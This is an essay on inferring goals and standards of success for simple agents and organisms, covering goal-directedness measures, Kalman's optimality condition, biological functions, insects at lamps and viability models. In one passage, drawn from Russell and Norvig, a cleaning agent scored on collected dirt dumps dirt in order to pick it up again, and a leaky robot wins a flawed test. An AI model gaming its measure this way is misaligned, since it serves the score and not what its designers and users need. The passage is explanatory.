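A preference for simple explanations does not eliminate these absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses a pair. Each of the three pairs needs only a program for the policy plus a few extra lines. No pair can have a much shorter program, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. So the absurd pairs are within a fixed number of lines of the simplest explanation. The explanation we would regard as correct is probably longer, since it also has to record which parts of the behaviour are mistakes.

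The bird of prey that always wounds its victims presents this difficulty. "It wants to kill and aims badly" and "it wants to wound and aims well" predict the same dives, and we can't decide between them by counting lines of code. The argument is weaker for very simple agents. The cleaning robot's policy has two lines, so a few extra lines are a large addition, and we might well be able to choose an explanation by preferring the simpler one. That would probably be the bare policy, with no goal at all.

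### The blue-minimizing robot

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* illustrates the same problem. It describes a robot that fires its laser wherever the blue in its camera image passes a threshold. Anyone who watched the robot in an ordinary setting would conclude that its goal was to eliminate blue objects.

The essay then puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of something blue. A machine with the goal of reducing blue in the world would destroy the projector. This robot instead shoots at the hologram, without effect, every time it enters the room. In another test, somebody fits a lens that inverts the colours the camera receives. The robot doesn't resist the lens or correct for it, and it starts shooting at yellow things. Adding a module with human-level intelligence, which understands holograms but has no control over the laser, doesn't change the robot's behaviour.

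An observer could keep attributing a goal to the robot by revising the goal to something like "minimise whatever registers as blue in the current visual system, except for holograms". The essay compares such revisions to overfitting a curve, and concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The comparison is right because each revision fits what the robot has already done, but the observer finds out that it is needed only when the robot does something unexpected. The original description of the robot as a camera and a threshold predicted all of this behaviour.

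The essay's stronger claim, that the robot is not minimising anything, doesn't follow from the tests alone. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai imagined a robot that behaves identically but does have a goal. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, dislikes blue cells, and always predicts that a shot will turn a blue cell some other colour. For this robot, firing at the hologram is rational but based on a false belief. An observer can't tell the two robots apart by their behaviour. The tests do show that "less blue in the world" is a poor guide to that behaviour outside ordinary rooms, whichever robot is being tested.

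### Kalman's condition

All of these results depend on letting the observer consider any goal, including the goal of behaving exactly as the agent behaves. If fewer goals are allowed, assuming that the behaviour is optimal can rule some of them out. Suppose a robot shuttles forever between rooms A and B, and rewards may depend only on which room it is in. If one room were worth more, the robot would do better to stay there. The shuttling is therefore optimal only if the two rooms are worth the same, so an observer can rule out a preference for either room as the explanation.

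Rudolf Kalman proved a much more general result of this kind in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). He considered systems whose state x, a list of numbers such as angles and speeds, changes according to

ẋ = Ax + bu.

Here ẋ is the rate of change of x, u is a single control signal such as the force from a motor, A describes how the system moves by itself, and b describes how the control affects it. The reactive controller follows the rule u = −kx. Each candidate goal is to minimise the total, over all future time, of u² plus a weighted sum of squares and products of the state variables.

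Kalman asked which controllers are optimal for *some* cost of this form. His answer was that a stable controller is optimal if and only if

|1 + k(iωI − A)⁻¹b| ≥ 1 for every frequency ω.

Here I is the identity matrix and i is the square root of −1. Engineers call the quantity between the bars the return difference. It measures the difference between a signal of frequency ω that they feed into the cut feedback loop and the signal that comes back. In words, a stable controller is optimal for some such cost function exactly when its feedback does not amplify disturbances at any frequency.

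A one-variable case shows why some stable controllers fail Kalman's condition. Let x be the tilt of a balancing robot that topples if left alone, with ẋ = x + u and u = −kx. Any k above 1 keeps it upright. The condition becomes (k − 1)² ≥ 1, so a stable controller with k below 2 isn't optimal for any cost in the class. If the robot starts with a tilt of 1, the totals over all future time are as follows.

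| k | Total squared tilt | Total squared effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The controller with k = 1.5 corrects so weakly that the robot stays tilted for a long time and has to keep pushing. Setting k to 2 reduces both the tilt and the effort, so no way of weighing the two could make 1.5 the best choice. But k = 3 is optimal when squared tilt counts three times as much as squared effort, so in that case an engineer can work backwards from the behaviour to a trade-off.

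The result is informative only because Kalman restricts the allowed costs. If the cost could be (u + 1.5x)², the controller with k = 1.5 would have zero cost and be optimal. Kalman's class excludes this cost because expanding the square gives a term that multiplies the state by the control. The cost penalises any departure from what the controller already does, which is the same trick as McGregor's environment. Kalman's test also doesn't measure success in the everyday sense. A robot with k = 1.5 stays upright, and its owner may never notice that it could do so with less effort.

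### Scoring how well a goal explains behaviour

Noisy or clumsy agents are rarely optimal for anything interesting, so several researchers have replaced the yes-or-no question of whether behaviour is optimal with a score for how well the hypothesis that an agent has a goal explains its behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent and not what they call a device. A device model maps the system's inputs to its outputs directly. An agent model names a goal, works out the best actions for it, and allows for some rate of error. Let M_g be the average probability that the agent models give to the observed actions, and M_d the average for the device models. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

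P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tested this in a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where the experimenter could steer a triangle along any path. The agent models had four possible goals, one for each balloon. A device model chose the next move from the last move and the kind of cell in front, so it could follow a wall, for instance. There are about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules of this type. The method attributed some paths to devices and others to agents. It could still recognise an agent that changed its goal partway, if such changes were rare.

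Putting numbers into their formulas shows how much the verdict depends on the models. Suppose the triangle takes ten steps in a straight line across empty cells, always in the same context, towards a distant red balloon. If each step is the only best one for reaching red, M_g is about 1/44 and M_d is 1/286, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is about 87 per cent. If all four balloons are directly behind the triangle, the same ten steps give a probability of less than one in a thousand. That contrast seems right, but a device that always goes straight would also score 87 per cent if a balloon were ahead of it. The device models do worse here because they have to estimate the probability of each of four moves, while an agent model has to estimate only one error rate. The observer would need to move the balloon to find out more.

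MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better we can predict an agent's decisions by supposing that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. They represent the goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to outcomes. Since an agent may pursue a goal badly, they consider a whole range of competence. For each level of expected utility that an agent could attain, they take the policy that attains it while being otherwise as random as possible. When there is a single decision, these policies have the form

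π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d, s]),

where d is a decision, s is the situation, and E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of deciding d in s. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy chooses the better option more and more reliably. The score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the average log-probability that the best-fitting of these policies gives to the agent's actual decisions, minus the average log-probability from random guessing.

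MacDermott and colleagues' main example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting policy does the same, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Guessing gives log(1/2), or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. They prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, that a purely random policy scores zero, and that an agent scores zero for any utility its decisions can't affect.

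In small grid-world experiments, they found that the score fell towards zero as they made a good policy act at random more often. Optimal policies also scored lower when they made the task easier. This fits the case of the robot in the cupboard, where almost any policy would succeed.

A high score still doesn't mean the agent is doing well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly. They note that one could make the score negative for agents that do worse than chance. The signed score separates pursuit from avoidance, but only relative to a utility function that somebody has already chosen. When the utility function is unknown, they search a set of candidates for the one that best predicts the behaviour. The fleeing mouse would then count as an expert at avoiding cheese, and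 the score would no longer reflect its failure to eat.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted something easier to compute. They compare two ways in which a policy might have arisen, for example by drawing a reward function at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, or by drawing a policy at random. The goal-directedness of a policy π₀ is the ratio

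G(π₀) = P(π₀ | drawn through a reward) / P(π₀ | drawn directly).

The method trains a classifier to predict a policy's origin. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from a reward, and the two origins were equally likely beforehand, then G is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most states, because an agent usually has to look several steps ahead to do well on them.

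Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small decision problems with ten states and four actions, solved half of them for an optimal policy and assigned random policies to the rest. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether the policy ever kept the agent in the same state. Policies it rated as goal-directed did this less and reached more of the other states. This makes sense when rewards are scattered at random, but a robot whose job is to stay where it is put would get a low rating however well it did that job.

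They also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, giving it a training signal either on every token (a word or piece of a word) or on one randomly chosen token in each passage. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds of model from their internal activations. When they tested it on models fine-tuned with a different set of problems, it rated one-token training as the sparsest, ten-token training as intermediate and full training as the densest. What the classifier had learned therefore carried over between datasets, but it is much less clear that it had learned to detect goals, because nobody has shown that a model trained on one token in each passage pursues goals more than a model trained on all of them. The experiment also examined the models' internal states instead of their behaviour, which raises separate problems.

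### What the measures take for granted

Rajcic and Søgaard object that measures of this kind depend on assumptions about what goals and agents are. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has independently of the model.

One of their examples removes the cheese from the mouse's grid. No strategy can then get the mouse any cheese, so nobody can distinguish searching for it from wandering about, and MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score possible in such a grid, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That reply seems unfair, because a score of zero means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal. But the example does expose a limitation of MEG. The salmon whose stream has dried up would score zero for getting home, and so would a salmon that stayed in the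 sea. A researcher can use MEG to tell them apart only by measuring them in an environment where the stream is flowing.

Their worry about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger, and it might want to eat now or to secure a meal for later. In a grid with one piece of cheese and two directions, all of these goals predict the same movements and get the same score. More experiments would separate some of them, as unplugging the charger separates "be at the charger" from "have a full battery" for the cleaning robot. But the experimenter has to think of a distinction before testing it. The robot that shuttles between two rooms seemed to have no preference because the description included only the rooms. If it is carrying parcels from A to B, a reward for delivered parcels explains its trips.

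Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise the assumption that there is a single agent whose surroundings don't respond strategically. If two mice want the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. The researcher then needs game theory and assumptions about whether the mice cooperate and what they know, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

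These objections don't make the scores arbitrary, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. Once someone has specified the grid, the possible moves and the utility of cheese, a mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, whoever does the calculation. The standard of success comes from that specification. In the essay's hypothetical, the US Department of Homeland Security might have built the blue-minimizing robot to attack terrorists in blue uniforms. If so, shooting at a hologram is a failure because of what the Department wanted, which nobody could have worked out from the robot's shots.

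## Can the purpose for which an agent was built or selected supply the standard?

Someone who builds a machine usually wants it to bring about some result, and we can judge the machine by that result whether or not anything inside it represents the result. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig take this approach in the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their artificial intelligence textbook, where they define a performance measure as a way of scoring the sequence of environment states that occurs while the agent acts. The designer chooses the measure, and the agent may contain no representation of it.

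Russell and Norvig score an agent by the state of its environment rather than by its own view of how it is doing, because otherwise it could get a perfect score by deluding itself. A reactive agent has no such view, but scoring it by its sensor readings would create the same problem. A vacuum cleaner scored by how often its dirt sensor read "clean" would get a perfect score if the sensor were clogged and always gave that reading.

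Russell and Norvig's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It senses which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty, it sucks, and otherwise it moves to the other square. The measure gives one point for each clean square after each of 1,000 steps. If both squares start dirty, the agent gets one point on each of the first two steps and two points on each of the other 998, for a total of 1,998. They claim that no other agent has a higher expected score if clean squares stay clean and the designer knows the layout in advance.

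The agent's policy is rational under the first measure but irrational under one that also subtracts a point for every move. The agent keeps moving between two clean squares, makes 998 moves and ends with 1,000 points, while an agent that stopped after cleaning the second square would get 1,997.

A designer can easily choose a bad measure. If the score is the amount of dirt the agent picks up, the agent can raise it by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. In an older version of the example, from Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), a clever agent brings in a fresh load of dirt each morning. They admit there that weighing the collected dirt is easier than finding out how clean the floor is, which is probably why people are tempted to weigh it.

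A reactive robot won't plan this trick, but it can benefit from it by accident. Suppose a manufacturer tests several models in a room with 100 grams of dust and keeps whichever model picks up the most. A robot that works properly picks up 100 grams, but one whose bag leaks half of what it takes in picks up 100 grams, then the 50 that leaked out, then 25, and so on, for a total approaching 200. The manufacturer will choose the leaky robot, although nobody wanted a robot that leaks.

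### When intention, specification and need differ

The leaky robot does well by the written measure and badly by what the manufacturer intended. With McFarland's robotic sheepdog, what the designer intended differed from what the person working with the robot needed. One machine can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose the specification for the cleaning robot requires it to always get back to its charger in a room where the charger is at most 6 steps away. An engineer sets the threshold T to 7, so that the robot arrives with at least 1 unit of charge. The engineer intends that no owner should ever have to rescue a dead robot. An owner then puts the robot in a larger room, where it sometimes runs out of power 9 steps from the charger.

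This robot meets its specification, because it would always get home in the room the specification describes. It doesn't do what the engineer intended or what the owner needs. Each of these three standards is relevant to a different complaint, so none of them is the one true standard. If a robot doesn't meet its specification, somebody should repair it. If the specification doesn't match what the engineer intended, somebody should rewrite the specification. If the engineer never meant the robot for large rooms, the owner should have bought a different one.

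Sometimes the designer's intention doesn't settle the matter either. Russell and Norvig imagine two cleaners that keep the floor equally clean on average, one by doing a mediocre job all the time and the other by cleaning energetically and taking long breaks. A designer who only thought "keep the floor clean" has no existing preference between the two and has to make a new decision.

Putting a measure into numbers forces some of these decisions. *The Vacuum World*, a piece of code for a simulated cleaner, gives 100 points for each piece of dirt, subtracts one point for each step, and subtracts 1,000 if the agent doesn't return to where it started. Failing to return therefore lowers the score as much as missing ten pieces of dirt. That weighting affects the score whether or not the programmer considered it.

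### Functions without a designer

Nobody designed a moth, so nobody can tell us what its reflexes are for. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a way to answer the question anyway in an article of 1973 which, according to Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, decisively changed the direction of the debate. On Wright's account, the function of X is Z if

- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z is a consequence of X's being there.

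Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because pumping helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product. Philosophers call pumping a selected effect because natural selection favored hearts for doing it.

The purpose for which an agent was built or selected gives a reason to treat some of its regular effects as successes and ignore others. A cleaning robot reliably wears out the carpet, but nobody built it because it does that. The account also applies to things that couldn't have goals. As Okasha points out, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

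A trait can also fail, because it keeps its function even when it doesn't perform it. In *Function and Teleology*, Garson gives the examples of kidneys malfunctioning in glomerulonephritis and nerve sheaths malfunctioning in multiple sclerosis. A trait may even perform its function only rarely. Ruth Millikan, one of the philosophers who developed Wright's idea, observed that hardly any sperm fertilise an egg, although that is what sperm are for. This resolves the problem of the bird of prey that only wounds its victims every time. If its ancestors' dives spread through the population because they killed prey, this bird's dives fail, however consistent they are.

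Artificial selection can also produce functions that nobody wrote down. Faith, in *In Defence of Functional Analysis*, describes an experiment in which Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada evolved neural networks to control a small wheeled robot. The score rewarded movement and avoiding obstacles, and didn't mention recharging. But a robot that ran out of power couldn't go on moving, and the networks evolved to take the robot back to its charging area. On Wright's account, recharging is a function of that behaviour, because it helps to explain why the behaviour spread. (The best network wasn't a pure reflex. One of its internal units tracked the distance to the charger.)

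### Plankton that follow the light

A function can differ from the state an animal maintains. In Wright's example, plankton move up and down each day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. According to Okasha's correction, the benefit is probably safety from predators, not the steady oxygen supply that Wright supposed. Light would then matter as a cue to danger, since fish that hunt by sight find plankton more easily in bright water.

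Recent field data fit the correction. For *High-resolution in situ imaging reveals size-specific moonlight responses in zooplankton* (2026), Dickerson, Jechow and colleagues lowered a camera through a German lake 70 times on four dates. Near the new moon, water fleas and their relatives averaged 9.1 metres deep by day and 6.9 at night, though individuals varied a great deal. Larger animals, which are easier for fish to see, avoided light more strongly than smaller ones. The team didn't measure predation directly, but they found enough oxygen at every depth to rule out a shortage as the explanation for the movement in that lake.

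Better evidence comes from chemistry. *Finding the fish factor* (Pohnert, 2019) reports that the water flea *Daphnia* moves to deeper water by day when it detects a substance that fish produce. It would be hard to see why fish should matter if the benefit were constant light or a steady supply of oxygen.

Suppose the plankton live with a predator that hunts by smell in the dark. They could keep the light around them exactly constant and still get eaten. They would be succeeding if judged by the state they maintain, but failing if judged by the function. The second verdict seems better, because keeping the light constant only ever helped plankton through its connection with safety. Faith makes the general point that an animal usually responds to a pattern of light because the pattern is related to something else that matters to it. A plant growing towards the light is an exception, since it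 uses the light itself.

### Insects that turn their backs to a lamp

Insects at lamps are a real case of the same kind. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, filmed insects near lamps and reconstructed their flight in three dimensions. At close range, most of the insects flew at right angles to the lamp, with their backs tilted towards it, instead of heading for it.

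Most flying insects have some form of this reflex, which biologists call the dorsal light response. It is a very simple policy in which the insect finds the brightest region and turns its back to it. For nearly the whole history of insect flight, the brightest region has been the sky, even at night, so an insect that followed the rule stayed the right way up. Staying upright matters because an insect's wings push it in a roughly fixed direction relative to its body, so if the body tilts, the push tilts too. Most of an insect's other senses register how fast it is rotating, not which way is up.

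Near a lamp, the rule produces three kinds of flight. An insect passing to one side banks towards the lamp, so its wings pull it round in an orbit. If it is flying away from the lamp, it tips backwards, climbs steeply and loses speed. If it passes over the lamp, it flips upside down and dives to the ground.

To test the explanation, Fabian and colleagues scored the direction of insects' tilt from −1, directly away from the lamp, to 1, directly towards it. Common darter dragonflies averaged 0.84 near a lamp and 0.17 in darkness. When the team shone ultraviolet light onto a white sheet on the ground, insects above it tumbled out of the air, but they flew normally under a lit sheet stretched overhead. In 300 simulated flights, insects with the tilting rule mostly stayed near the lamp, while those without it moved away at a median of 1.85 metres per second.

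The team also found evidence against an older theory, that insects steer by the moon and mistake the lamp for it. An insect doing that should keep the lamp on the same side of its body. When the researchers switched off one lamp and switched on another, the insect reversed the direction of its orbit in 25 of the 37 recordings in which it moved to the new lamp.

Tilting may not be the full explanation. The team didn't test what brings insects to a lamp from a distance, and the oleander hawkmoths and vinegar flies in their experiments flew over lamps without trouble. *Phototaxis Characteristics of Lymantria xylina* reports that about a third of the males of another moth species flew straight at the lamp in indoor tests.

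Where the explanation does hold, the insect's reflex is working as it always has, with no defect comparable to a diseased kidney or a thermostat's faulty sensor. But the reflex isn't keeping the insect upright, which is what selection favoured it for. An observer who inferred the insect's goal from its movements might conclude that it wanted to circle the lamp and was doing so very well.

### Adaptations that are no longer adaptive

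An adaptation is a trait that selection favoured in the past because of some effect it had. A trait is adaptive if it helps its bearer survive and reproduce in its current environment. An insect's habit of turning its back to the light is both an adaptation and adaptive under an open sky. Near a lamp, the habit is still an adaptation, since the insect's ancestry hasn't changed, but it is no longer adaptive.

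Biologists call this an evolutionary trap. A cue that used to accompany a benefit now accompanies harm, because the environment changed faster than selection could change the response. *A review of the effects of artificial light at night* describes insects at lamps that burn, get stuck inside, exhaust themselves, or are eaten by predators that have learned to wait there.

Seth's *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis* sets out two conditions from Peter Godfrey-Smith that help explain when traps occur. Godfrey-Smith was asking when an organism benefits from responding flexibly to its environment. The first condition is that things the organism can't sense directly vary in ways that matter to it. The second is that those things stay reliably connected to something it can sense. Lamps break the second condition because brightness no longer indicates which way is up,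 even though that matters as much as it did before.

The two verdicts can also differ in the opposite way. Suppose some moths ignore lamps because of an eye defect that selection never favoured. In a city the defect might save their lives, so it would be adaptive without being an adaptation. We need the historical verdict to explain why insects have a reflex and the current one to decide whether to dim the streetlights.

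Alex Kacelnik, who studies how animals make decisions, drew a related distinction in *Meanings of Rationality* (2006). He separated three ways in which people use the word "rational":

| Kind of rationality | What makes a choice rational |
|---|---|
| Philosophers' and psychologists' | The agent reached it by reasoning |
| Economists' | It is consistent with the agent's other choices, as if the agent were maximising some quantity |
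| Biologists' | It maximises the agent's inclusive fitness, which counts effects on relatives' reproduction as well as its own, across the relevant circumstances |

The first kind depends on what happens inside the agent, so a reflex can't have it. The second requires only consistent choices. An agent that picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C, whatever process it uses. But consistency is a weak standard of success, because an insect that always circled lamps could be consistent. The third kind also requires the agent to maximise a particular quantity. The agent doesn't have to represent that quantity or compare policies itself, because in earlier generations the individuals with worse policies left fewer descendants.

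If a biologist can exclude any conditions from the "relevant circumstances" after seeing an animal fail in them, every animal will count as rational. The biologist needs independent evidence about which conditions shaped the behaviour. There is some for insects at lamps, because light from overhead restored normal flight. Kacelnik's biological standard is also stricter than having a function, because selection can spread a reflex just because it works better than the existing alternatives, even if a much better one was possible.

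### Functions too vague to fix one standard

The insect's reflex keeps its back to the brightest region. Under the sky, this keeps the insect upright and therefore in the air, which helps it survive and reproduce. Each of these effects helped the reflex to spread. An insect circling a lamp is succeeding if the reflex's function is to keep its back to the brightest region, but failing if the function is any of the other effects. Okasha says choosing one effect in such a chain as "the" function is partly a matter of convention.

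Philosophers have argued about this question mostly through the example of a frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving thing. Karen Neander held that the frog's visual system has the function of detecting such things, so it makes no mistake when the frog snaps at a pellet. Millikan held that the standard is whether the frog catches food, since catching pellets would not have helped frogs leave more descendants.

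For judging success, Millikan's answer seems better, at least at the near end of the chain. Turning their backs to the light helped insects only when the light was above them. Natural light has also come from the side, at dawn, at the edge of a forest, or when the moon is low. Fabian and colleagues say that nobody yet understands why insects don't tilt towards the moon. If selection turns out to have given them a way to correct for light that isn't overhead, that would be direct evidence that the reflex is for staying upright. The far end of the chain is less of a worry. If a bat eats an insect that is flying level, we have no reason to say that the insect's reflex failed.

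A function can also leave amounts unspecified. "Avoid predators" doesn't specify how deep a water flea should go. If only predators mattered, it should stay at the bottom all the time, but the warmer water is near the surface. Dickerson and colleagues found that on moonlit nights small animals moved up into warm water that the large ones had left, and they suggest that the small ones faced less competition there. To judge whether a given depth is good, a biologist has to weigh warmth and food against danger, and the function of a single trait doesn't provide the weights. Reproductive success would provide them in principle, but it is hard to measure.

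An organism's traits and behavior don't always promote its own reproductive success. In one of Okasha's examples, some male fruit flies carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm carrying a Y. These flies produce far fewer sperm, but the genes spread because they get into a larger share of the sperm that survive. In another, a parasite makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may swallow it. The parasite needs to get into a sheep, so the climb benefits the parasite but harms the ant. Okasha concludes that we can treat an organism as if it had one overall goal only when its traits mostly serve the same end. They usually do, because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing internal conflict. When they don't, a biologist has to specify whose success is being judged.

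### A duplicate with no history

Suppose lightning happens to assemble an exact copy of a moth out of loose atoms. By reflex, the copy turns its back to the sky, and it flies as well as the original. But it has no ancestors, so selection never favoured its reflex for anything, and on the selected-effect theory the reflex has no function. If both moths circle a lamp until they die, the theory implies that only the original's reflex has failed. Critics find this absurd because the two moths are physically identical.

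Defenders of the theory, including Millikan and Neander, accept the result because some properties do depend on history. A perfect copy of a banknote, for example, is still a forgery. They add that the theory is meant to explain the functions biologists study, so our intuitions about miraculous moths shouldn't count for much. This is a fair defence of the theory as an account of functions, but the theory is less satisfying as an account of success, because part of what is bad about circling the lamp is that the moth dies, and the copy dies too. It helps to distinguish adaptations from adaptive behaviour, since only the original moth's behaviour is an adaptation, but neither moth's behaviour is adaptive at the lamp.

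Bigelow and Pargetter's *Functions* defends a theory that looks forwards instead of back. Roughly, a trait has a function if it tends to help its bearer survive in its natural habitat. The copy's reflex would then have a function from the start. But the theory has to say what the copy's natural habitat is. For an ordinary moth, we would probably say it is the kind of place its ancestors lived in, which makes function depend on history again. If the copy's habitat is wherever it appeared, and it appeared under a streetlight, its reflex would not tend to help it survive there and so would have no function.

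A copy of the cleaning robot is an easier case. Once somebody uses it to clean a floor, that person's purpose gives us a standard, whatever the robot's origin. Nobody can give the copy of the moth a standard in quite the same way, although a biologist could still judge how well it flies by comparing it with ordinary moths.

The objection also applies to ordinary evolution, without any lightning. Some insect was the first to have a mutation that made it turn its back to the sky a little more reliably than its neighbours did. Selection hadn't yet favoured the mutation, so on the historical theory it had no function, though it was already keeping the insect in the air. It gained a function later, once it had spread because of that benefit. There need not be an exact generation in which this happened. But anyone who says the first insect was doing well has to point to what the mutation was doing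 for it at the time.

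## Can an agent's own survival supply the standard?

The first insect with the mutation was doing well because staying in the air helped it to stay alive. The standard here is whether a behaviour helps to keep the agent going now, regardless of its ancestry. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) traces this idea back to Aristotle and Kant. On this view, selection favoured the mutation because it already had a function in keeping insects alive. The copy of a moth that lightning assembled would therefore have functions too.

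### Essential variables and the viable region

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave the idea a form that engineers could use in *Design for a Brain* (1952). An animal's essential variables are the quantities, such as temperature and stored energy, that must stay within certain limits for it to live. Ashby counted behaviour as adaptive if it keeps these variables within those limits. Maes's "viability zone" applies much the same idea to robots.

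Some essential variables run down unless the agent gets something from its surroundings. Barandiaran (2004), in *Adaptive Behaviour, Autonomy and Value systems*, writes the simplest case as

ė = i − k.

Here ė is the variable's rate of change, i is what comes in from the environment, and k is a constant drain. For the cleaning robot's charge, k is 1 unit per step, and i is zero except at the charger.

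Let x be the state of the agent and its surroundings together. The viable region K is the set of states in which every essential variable is within its limits. Some states in K are already hopeless. A cleaning robot that is 6 steps from its charger with 4 units of charge is still running, but no policy can get it home. To judge a policy π, we therefore need a smaller set:

V(π) = {x in K : an agent that starts at x and follows π never leaves K}.

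Barandiaran calls an agent autonomous if it always moves from one viable state to another. K as a whole usually fails this test because of the hopeless states, and V(π) is the largest part of K that passes it.

### Which thresholds keep the cleaning robot running

Suppose the robot has charge c and is d steps from its charger. It is in K as long as c is at least 1. If it goes straight to the charger, it arrives with c − d units, so it can survive only if c ≥ d + 1. The threshold T determines how long it wanders before turning back.

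| T | Farthest it can be from the charger when it turns back | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 steps | It stops one step short |
| 6 | 6 steps | It arrives with 0 units, which is too few |
| 7 | 6 steps | It arrives with 1 unit |
| 8 | 6 steps | It arrives with 2 units |
| 19 | 1 step | It arrives with 18 units |
| 20 | It never leaves | It stays fully charged |

With T = 5 or T = 6, V(π) is empty, because even if the robot gets home once, it recharges, wanders off again, and may be too far away the next time. With T = 7, V(π) contains every state in which c ≥ d + 1. These are all the states from which any policy could survive, so raising T further can't make the set larger.

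Thresholds of 5 and 6 therefore clearly fail by the standard of survival. But we can't use survival to rank thresholds of 7 and above, or to criticise a robot that never leaves its charger.

### Acting before the limit

The theory of autopoiesis had a similar problem. It defines a living thing as a network of processes that produces its own parts, and the network either keeps going or it doesn't. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) added a condition called adaptivity. When an adaptive system gets close enough to the limit at which its network would stop, it responds differently depending on whether it is moving towards the limit or away from it, and it acts to slow or reverse any movement towards it.

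The robot that survives in a cupboard by bumping into its charger isn't adaptive, because its behavior doesn't change as its charge falls. The robot with T = 7 is probably minimally adaptive. Its gauge measures only the level of charge, not its direction of change, but away from the charger the level can only fall. Barandiaran and Moreno argue that adaptivity also requires a regulatory subsystem that is partly decoupled from the rest of the system. The gauge and threshold might count as a crude one, since an engineer can change T without touching the battery or the wheels.

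Barandiaran and Egbert object that Di Paolo's definition is hard to use for measurement because it doesn't specify how close to the limit is close enough, or how to calculate a system's tendency to approach it. The definition also describes how an agent survives more than how well the agent does. The robots with T = 7 and T = 19 both turn back before they run out of charge, so both meet the definition.

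### A simulated cell whose chemistry fixes its limits

Researchers who build models in Ashby's style usually set the limits of K themselves and then look for behaviour that stays within them. The roboticist Randall Beer worked this way, although he admitted that separating the limits from the behaviour was "fundamentally somewhat artificial". Barandiaran and Egbert wanted the limits to come from the agent. They distinguished norm-establishing, the processes that determine what an agent needs, from norm-following, behaviour that tends to meet the need. For example, a cell's own chemistry would set a limit at 57°C if, above that temperature, its reactions produced waste faster than the waste could escape and the cell burst.

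Their simulated cell has just two quantities. A is the concentration of the chemicals that make up its metabolism, and F is the concentration of food. Two units of A can combine with one of F to make three of A. The reaction can also run backwards, and A decays by itself. With the rates they chose, the equation is

dA/dt = 0.5FA² − 0.075A³ − A.

If F stays at 1.4, A settles at 7.57 in a cell that starts with A above about 1.76, and falls to zero in a cell that starts below that. If F stays below about 1.1, every cell dies. Barandiaran and Egbert chose the reaction rates but didn't choose these limits separately.

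A cell can be heading for death and still recover. With A = 5 and F = 1, A falls at a rate of 1.875, so the cell will die if nothing changes. If F then rises to 1.4 while A is still 5, A grows at a rate of 3.125. Barandiaran and Egbert call a state precarious if the cell is heading for death but more food could save it, and terminal if food can no longer enter the cell fast enough to save it. For each precarious state, they find the smallest steady increase in F that would bring the cell back to safety. They call these required increases the normative field. Behaviour follows the norm if its effect on F is positively correlated with the field.

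To study behaviour, they let the cell move as the bacterium *E. coli* does. It runs in a straight line while food is increasing and tumbles in a random new direction when food is decreasing, with some error in its sensing. They show the paths of three cells that started at different distances from the richest food. One moved slightly the wrong way at first, then headed towards the food too late and died. Another started in a precarious state and made two wrong turns but survived, as did the third.

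These three paths show that following the norm is not the same as surviving, though they are too few to establish how often such cells survive. The cell that died was following the norm near the end, and one of the survivors had twice acted against it. In a second version, the cells always moved directly towards the food. They survived from more starting states than cells that couldn't move, but from some states they moved towards the food with no chance of reaching safety.

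Nothing inside the cell represents the norm. Barandiaran and Egbert say that norms have a "virtual character", because they concern what would happen to the cell under different conditions and do not themselves affect it. They also acknowledge that the cell follows its norm blindly. It senses food but not its own metabolism. Its behaviour works because more food is always better in this model. If a high concentration of food could burst the cell, the same behaviour might kill it.

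### Blood that clots without an injury

Real bodies also respond to substitutes for what matters to them. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how blood clots when an artery is damaged. Platelets, the small cell fragments that start the clot, detect the injury only indirectly, through a receptor for a short sequence of amino acids that repeats along collagen, a protein in the artery wall. An injury exposes the collagen, so the sequence is a reliable sign of a wound. Hill and colleagues call such a sign a marker. They suggest that responding to a marker is faster than assessing the injury, because the sequence stays the same while injuries vary enormously.

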